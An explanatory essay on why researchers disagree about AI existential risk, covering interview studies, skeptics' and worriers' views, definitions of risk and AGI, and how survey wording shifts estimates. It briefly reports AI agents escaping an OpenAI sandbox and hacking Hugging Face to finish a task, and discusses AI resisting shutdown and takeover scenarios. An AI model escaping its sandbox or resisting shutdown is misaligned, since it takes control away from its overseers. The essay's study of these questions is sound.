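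### What machine learning researchers told Gates

Vael Gates's interviews, which supplied the statements in Field's survey, are better evidence about researchers. Gates talked to 97 of them for 40 to 60 minutes each in February and March 2022, several months before ChatGPT's release. All but five came from lists of people who had submitted papers to two major machine learning conferences. About three quarters had heard of AI safety in some form, but only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment.

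Gates presented the researchers with the central argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. Of the 95 who gave some response, 55 said at some point that the argument was valid, and 30 of those 55 had never heard of AI alignment. If no answers are missing, about 62 percent of those who had heard of alignment accepted the argument, compared with about 53 percent of those who had not. Chance could easily produce a difference that small in a group this size. Knowing about the field apparently made little difference to whether a researcher found its main argument convincing.

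The researchers who disagreed gave several kinds of reasons:

- Developers will solve alignment problems in the normal course of building AI.
- Testing will catch dangerous behavior before a system goes into wide use.
- Nobody will give an AI the sort of objective that leads to disaster.
- Humans are not perfectly aligned with each other either, and society copes.
- Alignment does not need to be perfect.

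Gates also asked about instrumental convergence, specifically whether such systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off. The usual objections were that designers would not build systems with that incentive, or that people or other AIs would be watching them.

None of these objections requires knowledge of the alignment literature, and most people seem to have come up with them during the conversation. In a comment on *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates wrote that the five researchers chosen individually had thought about alignment "uncommonly much", while the larger group's arguments were generally "less carefully thought-through". This partly supports the familiarity explanation, but an objection thought up in a minute may still be right, and people who have studied the subject for years defend some of the same objections.

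About a fifth of the interviewees thought that humanity would never build AGI, usually because they could not see current progress leading there. Most of those who accepted the arguments about risk expected AGI to arrive eventually. A researcher who is sure that AGI is impossible has no particular reason to read about aligning it, so some interviewees were probably unfamiliar with the arguments because they were already unconcerned.

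The conversations seem to have had more effect than Field's readings. Five or six months later, 51 percent of participants said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work. However, they were reporting to the person who had interviewed them. Gates also said that the response rate was very low and that this biased the sample toward friendly people, although the invitation had not mentioned AI safety.

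Some researchers also dislike how the literature presents its arguments. For *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?*, Gates and Collin Burns showed introductory readings to 28 researchers who had published machine learning papers. They preferred technical pieces by other machine learning researchers to philosophical ones, and their recurring complaints were that readings were speculative, dwelt on fears or existential risk, and lacked empirical evidence. A researcher with these tastes could give up on a well-known book about superintelligence after twenty pages because it seemed unscientific, and later be counted in a survey as unfamiliar with the literature, but reading more of the same books would do little to persuade them.

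### Skeptics who know the arguments

Some of the best-known skeptics have studied the arguments closely or debated them with the people who made them. LeCun is one. In 2019 he argued about instrumental convergence with Russell and Bengio in a long public exchange on Facebook, and he still rejects it. Others have different reasons:

- Robin Hanson, an economist who earlier worked as an AI researcher, debated Yudkowsky at length in 2008. He expects many competing systems to improve gradually, so that no single one leaps ahead of the rest of the world.
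- Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, opposed Bengio in a public debate in Toronto in 2023. She doubts that a machine could be intelligent enough to overpower humanity but too stupid to understand what people meant by its instructions.
- Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, who have both done alignment research, argued in 2023 that AI is easy to control, because developers can inspect and alter a neural network in ways that nobody can inspect or alter a brain.
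- Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists known for their work at Princeton, think that AI will take decades to spread through society, as earlier technologies did, which leaves time for ordinary safeguards.
- David Thorstad, a philosopher who used to work at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argues that good ideas get harder to find, so AI that improves itself would run into diminishing returns.

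Safety researchers have answers to all of these objections. They reply to Mitchell, for instance, that a machine could fully understand what people meant and still not care. The skeptics already know these replies and have responses to them.

The familiarity explanation only has to be true of most unconcerned researchers, so a handful of informed skeptics would not refute it, given the thousands of researchers who have never looked into the matter. But informed skeptics may not be so rare. In Field's survey, more than a quarter of the people who knew about instrumental convergence still expected future AIs to be mere tools.

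People who know the literature and accept much of it also disagree about P(doom). Christiano and Yampolskiy both know the basic arguments, but Christiano's estimates are far lower. Debate does not reliably close such gaps. When skeptics and concerned experts spent eight weeks arguing about AI risk, they finished nearly as far apart as they had started.

### The same explanation in reverse

Many AI researchers attribute concern about AI to misunderstanding, much as Yampolskiy explains the lack of concern. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents to what extent "people's concerns about future risks from AI are due to misunderstandings of AI research". Forty-four percent answered "to a large extent" and 11 percent "almost entirely". Those two answers had totaled 59 percent the year before. Only 16 percent in 2023 said "not much" or "hardly at all".

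The question does not specify which people or which risks. Grace and colleagues suggest that respondents may have had the general public in mind, in which case they were not judging Hinton or Hubinger. Respondents who blamed misunderstanding could also still be concerned themselves. In the full survey, 58 percent of researchers gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5 percent. If the 671 were typical of the rest, at least one in eight of them gave such a probability and also thought that concern comes largely from misunderstanding.

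If concern came from misunderstanding AI research, the researchers who understand AI best should worry least. The survey has only rough measures of understanding, but they give this idea little support. Among researchers with more than 10,000 citations, 56 percent gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5 percent chance, almost the same as in the whole sample. The share was ten points lower, at 48 percent, among people with 20 or more years in their field. That difference is modest, and prior thought about superhuman machines seems to make a difference of about the same size in the other direction.

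Both sides are right that their opponents often lack relevant knowledge. Many machine learning researchers don't know the alignment literature, and many people who worry about AI couldn't explain how to train a neural network. But neither kind of ignorance predicts a person's estimate of the risk very well.

### What familiarity can explain

People seem to change their views most when the arguments are new to them. Gates had the impression that interviewees who had never considered when AGI might arrive were the most likely to revise their estimates during the conversation. This matches the Harvard experiment, where people who had heard only a little moved by 12 points on average and people who had heard a great deal moved by 3. A researcher with no settled view can form one in an hour, and in both studies the speaker took the risk seriously. Nobody has run the Harvard experiment with Mitchell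 or Narayanan as the speaker, so newcomers might become less concerned just as readily after hearing one of them.

The familiarity explanation is therefore more convincing for researchers who have no real opinion than for those who have one. It could account for some of the silence and inaction in machine learning, and for some of the gap in concern between the average conference author and the average safety researcher. It explains much less well why LeCun and Bengio, who shared a prize for the same research and have debated the risk in public for years, give estimates that differ by a factor of about two thousand.

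## Different ideas of what AI is and what counts as existential

Well-informed people may disagree about P(doom) partly because they understand the same words differently. Someone who takes "advanced AI" to mean very good software will probably give a lower P(doom) than someone who pictures a new kind of actor with its own plans, even if both have read the same papers. They may also mean different things by "existential", "AGI" and "safety".

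Even "risk" has at least four meanings, according to *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024). It can mean an unwanted event, the cause of that event, the event's probability, or that probability multiplied by the event's severity. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 1 percent could call the risk low, if they mean its probability, or enormous, if they mean that probability multiplied by eight billion deaths.

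### AI as a tool

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known recent version of the tool view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They treat AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity or the internet. Turning a new AI method into a useful product takes time, and hospitals or courts take much longer to reorganize their work around it. They think that where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do.

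On this view, a future AI system is a component of a product or an organization and has only as much power as people give it. Engineers already know how to limit systems they don't fully trust by restricting permissions, monitoring behavior and building in automatic cut-offs. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that people can control AI without aligning it, and that this "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Similarly, a bank doesn't need every employee to be honest, because no single employee can empty the vault.

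All of this could be true even if AI keeps improving. Narayanan and Kapoor think that many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the AI, so a system couldn't remove them by redesigning itself. They also expect large and unpredictable effects on society. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend new work, correctly predicted that people would misinterpret the word "normal". Narayanan and Kapoor now say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world.

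### AI as an agent

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) start from the fact that developers train modern AI instead of programming its behavior. They describe AI as grown rather than crafted because training produces hundreds of billions of numbers that nobody chose by hand.

They expect such systems to "want" things. According to *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the book's online supplement, an AI wants something if it behaves as though it does, whether or not it has feelings. Such an AI reliably steers the world toward a certain kind of outcome, anticipates obstacles and adapts when circumstances change.

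This kind of wanting is supposed to come with competence. Long projects go wrong in unforeseen ways, so a system that can finish one must keep finding new routes to the same result. In *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, Soares called earlier AI's weakness at long tasks and its lack of desire-like behavior "more-or-less the same fact". He expects AI to look increasingly like something with goals as it gets better at long tasks.

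Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that training would give AIs the goals developers intended. In their book, they predict that AIs will not hate anyone, but will have "weird, strange, alien preferences" and will wipe out humanity in pursuing them. They think that people who build superhuman AI will lose control of it by default, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025).

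Someone with this view can accept much of what Narayanan and Kapoor say about slow adoption. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to them on LessWrong, grants that AI's effects may arrive gradually at first and that some of their policy conclusions may be right. But it disputes that gradual effects would make AI a normal technology. Even if a company took ten years to install AI agents, it could still end up with one in every department.

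### What would count against each view

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If AI outperformed them at either task by a wide margin, that would weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI can far surpass people, as it has in chess, in only a few real-world tasks.

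Even this test depends on how "human ability" is defined. Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years, replied that evolution had no reason to make humans the best possible forecasters. But Narayanan and Kapoor define human ability as what trained people can do with their tools, which may include AI, rather than with their brains alone. They read Alexander's response several times and still could not work out where they disagreed with him.

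A serious loss of control despite ordinary precautions would be more direct evidence against the tool view. The agents that got out of OpenAI's sandbox in July 2026 look like a small example, but LeCun blamed the design of the sandbox. If people treat every escape as proof of a bad sandbox, no escape can ever count against the tool view. A fair test would need someone to say in advance which precautions are good enough. (A surprising jump in AI's abilities would not count, at least for Narayanan and Kapoor, who say that a new breakthrough should not make anyone more skeptical of their views.)

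The agent view has a similar problem. If wanting an outcome only means steering reliably toward it, then a system that finishes a difficult year-long project wanted to finish it by definition. The claim becomes testable when it adds, for instance, that the system will resist correction or pursue goals nobody gave it. An AI that ran such a project and let people stop or redirect it at any point would count against this stronger claim.

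Cooperation by weaker AI systems might not be good evidence of how superhuman AI, the subject of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, would behave. A weaker system has a reason to cooperate whatever its goals are, since it would lose a fight. That may be true, but it leaves little that could change their minds before it was too late. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose critics accuse them of doing work that will destroy the world, complain that the book relies on theory and parables instead of evidence. Researchers could get one kind of evidence without first building a superintelligence. If they learned to read a system's goals from its inner workings and to change them reliably, the comparison between training an AI and growing something would be much less convincing.

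### What podcast guests disagree about

Both optimists and pessimists about AI have explained their views on the Lex Fridman podcast, in interviews that typically last two to three hours. In *Why They Disagree*, Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025) used language models to find where these guests disagree. They had transcripts of 463 episodes, recorded between 2018 and April 2025.

GPT-4.1 first cut the transcripts into single-topic segments, and three models together summarized what each guest had said about AI. Two of them, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then separately broke each summary down into conclusions, the premises behind them and the links between the premises. GPT-4.1 compared the two versions and either chose one or wrote its own. Every premise had to be one of five types:

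- a present or past fact, such as LeCun's claim that intelligence does not by itself bring a desire to dominate
- a forecast, such as his expectation that AGI will arrive gradually
- a causal claim, such as the idea that gradual progress leaves time to develop safety measures
- a definition, such as the investor Marc Andreessen's rule that claims without testable hypotheses are religious speculation and not science
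- a moral judgment that something is good or bad

The models also supplied unstated premises that a guest's argument needed. They then labeled 1,130 conclusions about AI's risks and effects as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral, and paired opposed arguments on the same topic. For each pair, they looked for the root of the disagreement, meaning a split that does not depend on an earlier one.

Across 1,072 opposed pairs, 37 percent of the root disagreements were about causes, 27 percent about forecasts, 17 percent about definitions and only 1 percent about morals. The remaining 18 percent or so were about facts. On existential risk, Truong and colleagues describe the main causal disagreement as design versus emergence. Optimists think designers can determine how an advanced system behaves and correct it as they go, while pessimists think such systems develop properties that their designers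 cannot anticipate. This resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's contrast between crafting an AI and growing one.

The low figure for moral disagreement is believable, since hardly anyone on either side favors extinction. But the models compared arguments about how dangerous AI is, and values would probably matter more in arguments about what to do, such as how much danger to accept in exchange for curing diseases sooner.

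Definitions matter more than the study's emphasis on causes suggests. They made up about 4 percent of the premises but 17 percent of the roots. So guests seldom argued from a definition, but they often disagreed when they did.

The exact percentages may be unreliable. Truong and colleagues acknowledge that in earlier tests, language models tended to attribute too many disagreements to causal beliefs. One argument can also appear in many pairs, so a talkative guest with an unusual view has a large effect on the percentages. Some important premises came from the models. For example, LeCun's argument depends on AI safety developing as safety has in other complex technologies. The models listed this as an unstated premise with a confidence of 75 out of 100, though it is exactly what his opponents deny. Two doctoral students checked a revised version of the method on thirty summaries and found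 few omissions and nothing invented, but they were checking the arguments against summaries that language models had also written.

Truong and colleagues also make no claim about where the guests' beliefs came from. A person can hold a belief because of their employer or friends and still defend it with causal premises.

### Sudden and gradual catastrophe

People who agree about what AI is may still disagree about what an existential catastrophe would look like. Kasirzadeh distinguishes two kinds of existential risk. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk comes from many smaller harms that weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

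The philosopher Toby Ord has defended the decisive meaning, using "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event rather than any combination of events". Kasirzadeh thinks this leaves out the accumulative route to disaster, which she compares to climate change, where individually minor emissions add up to a large total.

Her main example is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda and fakes have ruined public debate, governments watch everyone, automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and hackers can get into almost everything through household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots follow, and governments that no longer trust each other cannot organize a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. No superintelligence is involved, and a healthier society might have survived the same attack.

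Two people can both give a P(doom) of 10 percent and appear to agree, even though each considers the other's catastrophe unlikely. One might think an AI takeover is close to impossible but give a scenario like Kasirzadeh's a 10 percent chance. The other might expect institutions to cope with propaganda and job losses but give a takeover a 10 percent chance. If the first person assumes the question is about takeover, their answer drops to nearly zero and the two appear to be far apart, although neither has changed their beliefs.

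Someone could think AI will always be a tool and still have a high P(doom), if they count accumulated harm. Most of the AI in Kasirzadeh's scenario does what a government, a company or a criminal wants. But someone else could reasonably blame the final collapse on war and leave it out of an estimate about AI.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that trouble can spread around the world but poor evidence that the damage would be permanent, since most economies recovered within a few years. A catastrophe is existential only if its damage is permanent, and a skeptic could accept every harm in her scenario but still expect the survivors to rebuild.

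### What people mean by "AGI" and "safety"

Narayanan once described a fairly near future in which chief executives could leave most of a company's big decisions to an AI. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on an effective altruism forum, says this sounds like roughly human-level AI. Two people could expect the same machine in 2035 and disagree about whether it is AGI.

The definition of AGI affects any P(doom) that is conditional on AGI. If an AI that advises executives counts as AGI, many futures with AGI will be fairly ordinary, and the conditional probability of catastrophe should be modest. If AGI has to outperform the best scientists and run its own research, it is less likely to arrive by any given date, but most people would consider it more dangerous, which can raise their estimate of the risk once it arrives.

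Narayanan and Kapoor think "AGI" is too imprecise a term for people to be sure it has arrived, even after the fact. They call superintelligence either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) complain that writers treat AGI less as a technology than as a magic substance that dissolves human institutions. They prefer to see AI as a social technology, comparable to markets and bureaucracies rather than to hammers or minds.

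"Safety" can mean that a product works reliably, that people cannot easily misuse it, or that it will never escape human control. The roboticist Sergey Levine told Fridman that current risks come more from unreliable systems and human misuse than from systems being too capable. When Truong and colleagues later expanded their analysis, the models had to label this statement as both optimistic about existential risk and pessimistic about system safety.

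LeCun and Yampolskiy also set different standards for a safe AI. LeCun compares AI with the turbojet, which engineers made safer over decades by improving one design after another. Yampolskiy compares permanent control of superintelligence with a perpetual motion machine, because it would require extremely complex software to run for a hundred years or more without a single bug. Turbojets have never met that standard. The two could therefore agree that AI will become as safe as a turbojet but never free of bugs, and LeCun could still call it safe while Yampolskiy still expected everyone to die.

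Beyond definitions, researchers disagree about whether people will get a second chance if AI goes wrong. Engineers learned from jet engines that failed, but nobody would learn from an AI failure that killed everyone. LeCun expects early failures to be small, and expects well-behaved AI systems to help stop those that go wrong.

### One set of beliefs, four numbers

The effect of definitions is easiest to see when one person's beliefs stay the same. Suppose a researcher called Mara thinks there is a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2100. The table shows how she divides up the possible futures. All the numbers are invented.

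| What happens by 2100 | With AGI | Without AGI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI escapes control and everyone dies | 3% | 0% | 3% |
| AI takes control for good, but people survive | 5% | 0% | 5% |
| Misuse or accumulated harm ruins civilization for good, but people survive | 2% | 2% | 4% |
| No existential catastrophe from AI | 40% | 48% | 88% |
| Total | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Four interviewers now ask Mara for her P(doom):

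- The first asks about human extinction caused by AI by 2100, and she says 3 percent.
- Another includes permanent disempowerment by AI, so she adds 5 and says 8 percent.
- Another wants existential catastrophe from any AI-related cause. She adds the 4 percent for misuse and accumulated harm and says 12 percent.
- The last interviewer asks the same thing but tells her to assume that AGI arrives by 2100. Only the futures with AGI now matter. They add up to 50 percent, and 10 of those 50 points end in catastrophe, so she says 20 percent.

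Her highest answer is almost seven times her lowest. A journalist who saw only the numbers might report that she had become much more worried, or quote whichever number suited the article.

The choice of definition would change the estimate even more for someone who was certain that AI can't take over but very pessimistic about misuse. It would matter less for someone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks it would kill everyone, because that person's four answers would all be high. Mara's numbers show only that definitions can make a large difference. Even if definitions explained a factor of seven in the gap between LeCun's and Bengio's estimates, a factor of about 300 would remain.

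### Verbal and substantive disputes

A dispute is merely verbal if it disappears once both sides agree on what their words mean. In 2011, the philosopher David Chalmers proposed testing for this by banning the contested word and seeing whether the two sides can still find something to disagree about.

The test works well on a long-running argument over whether chess programs want to win. In the discussion under *Chess bots do not have goals*, a skeptic and a defender of the agent view can agree on almost everything about a program like Stockfish once they stop using words such as "want" and "goal". Both can say that it finds a way to checkmate whatever its opponent plays, and that it does nothing if someone knocks over the board. They still disagree about whether a far more general AI would be as relentless in the real world as Stockfish is within the rules of chess. The skeptic has seen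 no good argument that it would, and points out that any training environment is much simpler than the world.

The same test helps with the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face. LeCun said the agents were doing what people had asked them to do. Someone with the agent view might say that the agents wanted to finish their task and got around an obstacle. Both descriptions can be true in Yudkowsky and Soares's sense of "want". No definition will settle the remaining question of whether better sandboxes will hold more capable systems.

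The enlarged podcast analysis gives a rough idea of how often people only seem to disagree. Truong and colleagues had the models check whether one person could consistently hold both conclusions in an opposed pair. This was possible in 18 percent of 9,182 pairs on existential risk and 63 percent of 2,358 pairs on jobs. Some of the compatible pairs were about different things, and the models may have missed cases where two guests used the same word differently. Still, most of the disagreement about existential risk seems to be real.

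A shared vocabulary would resolve some of the disagreement. If everyone who gave a P(doom) specified the outcome, the deadline, the causes that count and any conditions the estimate assumes, Mara's answers would no longer seem to come from four different people. Two researchers could see whether they were worried about the same event. It would also be harder to use a low estimate of extinction risk to dismiss a warning about disempowerment.

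Agreeing on definitions would not bring most estimates together. About 83 percent of the roots of disagreement in the podcast study had nothing to do with definitions. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book listed three questions on which the book's argument depends: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. Two people could agree on every term in those questions and still give opposite answers.

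### Whether the usual vocabulary takes a side

Some people with the tool view would object to the standard terms. Asking whether an AI is aligned assumes that it has goals, which could be the wrong ones, and "takeover" implies an agent that takes control. Instrumental convergence is a thesis about agents, so it doesn't apply to a system that isn't one. A skeptic who agrees to discuss P(doom) in these terms may have already conceded the main point in dispute, that AI systems are agents.

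The history of the field gives this objection some support. Kasirzadeh notes that work on decisive risk developed around reinforcement learning, in which researchers model an AI as an agent that acts on an environment to earn rewards. Research on AI's social harms covered many other kinds of system. Narayanan and Kapoor say that a worldview's vocabulary, assumptions and ways of reading evidence reinforce each other. That is why they refuse requests to describe the world in 2035 or 2045. They think this kind of forecast makes sense only to someone who already expects superintelligence.

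The tool view also uses loaded words. Narayanan and Kapoor write that the risks of AI appear when people deploy it, not when they develop it. But OpenAI was still testing the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that an agent already counts as deployed if it can reach another company's servers. That is a reasonable use of the word, but it makes their claim about when AI becomes dangerous close to true by definition.

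Researchers can study how often a system keeps going after someone tells it to stop, or what it does when the permitted way to finish a task is blocked, without first deciding whether it has goals. People on either side of that question could accept the results, but they would probably still disagree about what the results imply for a much more capable system that nobody has built yet.

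## How surveys shape the numbers

AI Impacts has tried an exercise similar to the fictional Mara's on thousands of real researchers, randomly assigning them different versions of a question about extinction. Their answers differed much less than Mara's did. Other changes to a survey can have a much larger effect. In one experiment with members of the public, a new format cut estimates of extinction risk by a factor of hundreds of thousands. When another team asked AI researchers to name their biggest worry, only about 3 percent mentioned existential risk.

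### Four ways to ask about catastrophe

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues emailed everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at any of five leading AI conferences or in a leading AI journal. About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15 percent) responded. The invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Respondents could claim $50 for answering questions that took about 16 minutes. Most of the questions had also appeared in surveys in 2016 and 2022.

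Nearly every respondent had to estimate the chance of catastrophe in two ways. In the question described earlier, they had to assume that human-level AI will exist at some point and estimate the probability of five long-run outcomes, the worst of which was "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". In the other, they had to estimate the probability of human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Each person received one of three versions of this second question at random.

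| What respondents estimated | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human-level AI has extremely bad long-run effects (one of five outcomes) | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

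A newspaper could truthfully use the top row to report either that the typical researcher sees a 5 percent risk or that researchers put the risk at 16 percent on average. The mean is about three times the median because a minority gave very high numbers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the same question to 241 language models and got a median of 10 percent. The middle 90 percent of the models' answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, compared with 0 to 70 percent among the researchers. The models' answers probably reflect published polls and other human writing, so their agreement is not much evidence about the risk.

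Question wording explains very little of the spread among researchers. Asking about loss of control instead of AI advances in general raised the mean answer by 3.2 percentage points, which accounts for roughly 0.4 percent of the variation in individual answers to the two versions. Researchers who read the same question still gave answers dozens of points apart, though some may have understood it differently.

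### When a part seems likelier than the whole

The medians of 5 and 10 percent don't fit together. If people lose control of an AI and it kills everyone, then AI advances have caused human extinction. The general question covers that case along with others, such as terrorists using AI to design a pandemic. So:

P(catastrophe from AI) = P(catastrophe from loss of control) + P(catastrophe from AI in some other way)

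The last term can't be negative, so loss of control can't be more likely than the total. Anyone who answered both questions consistently would give loss of control a probability no higher than the total. If everyone did that, the median for loss of control would also be no higher than the median for the total, but it was twice as high.

Each person saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. But random assignment should have produced groups with similar opinions. Luck is an unlikely explanation for the gap, because a difference in means this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred, and Grace and colleagues report the same medians of 5 and 10 percent from 2022.

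Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported this kind of error in 1983. People in their study thought a flood that drowned over a thousand people was more likely when it was described as the result of an earthquake in California than when it could happen anywhere in North America for any reason. A specific cause makes an event easier to picture. The phrase "human inability to control" AI may have had the same effect, by giving respondents a way to picture extinction.

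A more charitable explanation is that some respondents assumed a loss of control and estimated how likely it was to end in extinction. That conditional probability could reasonably be higher. If so, the respondents were coherent, but the two groups answered different questions.

The doubling of the median also overstates the effect. People tend to give round numbers, so the median tends to jump straight from 5 to 10. In the loss-of-control group, 51.4 percent of the 661 respondents gave an answer of at least 10, and if about ten of them had said 5 instead, the median would have fallen below 10. The mean was only about a fifth higher than for the general question.

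Adding a deadline of 100 years lowered the mean by less than two points, which could be chance. Perhaps respondents think nearly all the danger lies in the next century, or they paid little attention to the deadline. The question with five outcomes had a mean over 40 percent lower, although it should have produced higher answers, if anything, since it assumed that human-level AI will exist and "extremely bad" could include more than extinction. Dividing 100 percent among five outcomes probably reminded people to leave room for the good ones.

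### Seventeen years or thirty-four

Format had a larger effect on estimates of when human-level AI will arrive. Grace and colleagues defined this as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of human-level AI to reach 10, 50 and 90 percent. The other half estimated the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years.

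Filling in dates and filling in probabilities are two ways to describe the same belief. But people who filled in dates reached a 50 percent chance after 17 years, around 2040, while those who filled in probabilities reached it after 34 years, around 2057. Both earlier surveys found a difference in the same direction. The 17-year gap is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast moved between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

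Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight and reported 2047. The formats may produce different forecasts because a list of dates acts as a hint. Someone with only a vague idea of the future may give middling probabilities to 10, 20 and 40 years because those look like the sensible range. If the list had been 5, 10 and 20 years, the same person might have given similar probabilities, which would imply a much earlier forecast.

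Another change of wording moved the date by 69 years. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, while others estimated this for every occupation. The combined forecast for a 50 percent chance was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation.

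Grace and colleagues list several possible reasons for this gap. Respondents who saw the occupations version had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought machines would take over last. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem harder. People may also associate occupations with physical work, or with employers replacing their staff, even though respondents were instructed to consider only what was feasible. Finally, only respondents who saw the tasks version were told to assume that no major disruption would hold back science.

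These results matter for any P(doom) with a deadline, because such an estimate depends partly on when powerful AI arrives. A skeptic who cites the 2116 forecast and a worried person who cites the 2040 one can both claim support from the same AI researchers.

### From 5 percent to 1 in 15 million

The most extreme effect of format appears in *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), a report by the economist Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute on a forecasting tournament. Karger described the experiment in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. His team recruited several hundred members of the public online and asked how likely humanity was to go extinct by 2100. The median answers were 5 percent for extinction from any cause and 2 percent for extinction caused by AI.

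The team then showed the same people eight or ten events with known low probabilities, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and this time had them answer in the form "1 in X". The median for extinction from any cause fell to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction from AI fell to 1 in 30 million, which was 600,000 times lower than before.

Karger thinks many people can't tell small probabilities apart. He recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance of it wiping out humanity at about 15 percent. That number would alarm most people who study the subject. Khan may have meant only that extinction was possible but unlikely, and picked a number that sounded low.

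The figure of 1 in 30 million may not reflect what the public really believes. In a follow-up, Karger's team removed the rarest of the examples, and several people picked the lowest number still on the list. They may have meant that extinction was as unlikely as anything the researchers could come up with. *Forecasting Existential Risks* also changed the format and the examples at the same time, so it can't show which lowered the estimates. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* proposed separating the two effects by showing some people rare events as percentages and others fairly common events as "1 in X".

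Examples of rare events can also raise estimates. During the podcast, the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, guessed that an American's chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting was below one in a million. After Karger told her the figure for lightning, she raised her guess to 1 in 70,000, close to the actual 1 in 50,000 or so. Karger expected such examples to help people estimate small probabilities in general, but did not yet have evidence that they do.

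*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) warns that when risks are written as "1 in X", readers sometimes take a bigger X for a bigger risk, so 1 in 700 seems more likely than 1 in 500. It recommends giving the same risk in more than one format. A survey could do this by showing respondents that 5 percent means 1 in 20 and letting them revise their answer.

### Whether researchers would do the same

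If AI researchers' estimates also fell by a factor of 600,000, the median of 5 percent would become roughly 1 in 12 million, and most of the concern in the 2023 survey would look like a product of the percent sign. AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely and gives several reasons:

- A person who really believes the risk is 0.0001 percent but feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1. It is hard to see how they would get to 5.
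- Many respondents gave 10 percent, 50 percent or more, and it would be strange if all of those were attempts to express a tiny number.
- Only one study has found the effect, and the answers people give after seeing examples may not be more reliable than the ones they gave before.
- People who have thought a lot about advanced AI have presumably come across other rare dangers, yet their estimates are slightly higher than those of people who have thought about it little.

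The argument about whole numbers is weaker than it looks because it applies equally well to the public, who could also have typed 0 or 1. Their median for extinction from any cause was 5 percent, but the same people later said 1 in 15 million. They probably had no settled number in mind and based their answers on whatever the question gave them. Researchers who had barely thought about the subject may have done the same.

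The argument that researchers have already thought about the subject is better. If 5 percent were just a careless answer, it should shrink as people think more about the subject, but it doesn't. Researchers also use probabilities at work. A Forecasting Research Institute employee commented on the announcement that the effect was probably smaller among experts, most of whom already had views. A critic agreed but pointed out that a much smaller effect would still be enormous. A ten-thousandfold drop in experts' estimates would turn 5 percent into 1 in 200,000.

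An experiment could settle this fairly easily. AI Impacts already assigns its questions at random, so it could give some researchers the "1 in X" version with examples. Karger said his team might try this with experts, but they had not done so at the time of the interview. Until someone does, it is reasonable to think the researchers' median is less sensitive than the public's to how the question is asked, but nobody knows by how much.

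### What worries researchers most

A team at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers in more than 90 countries, "What worries you most about AI?" According to Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the team sorted 3,718 written answers by hand, and existential risk came up in 3.4 percent of them.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
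| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Nothing | 1.4% |

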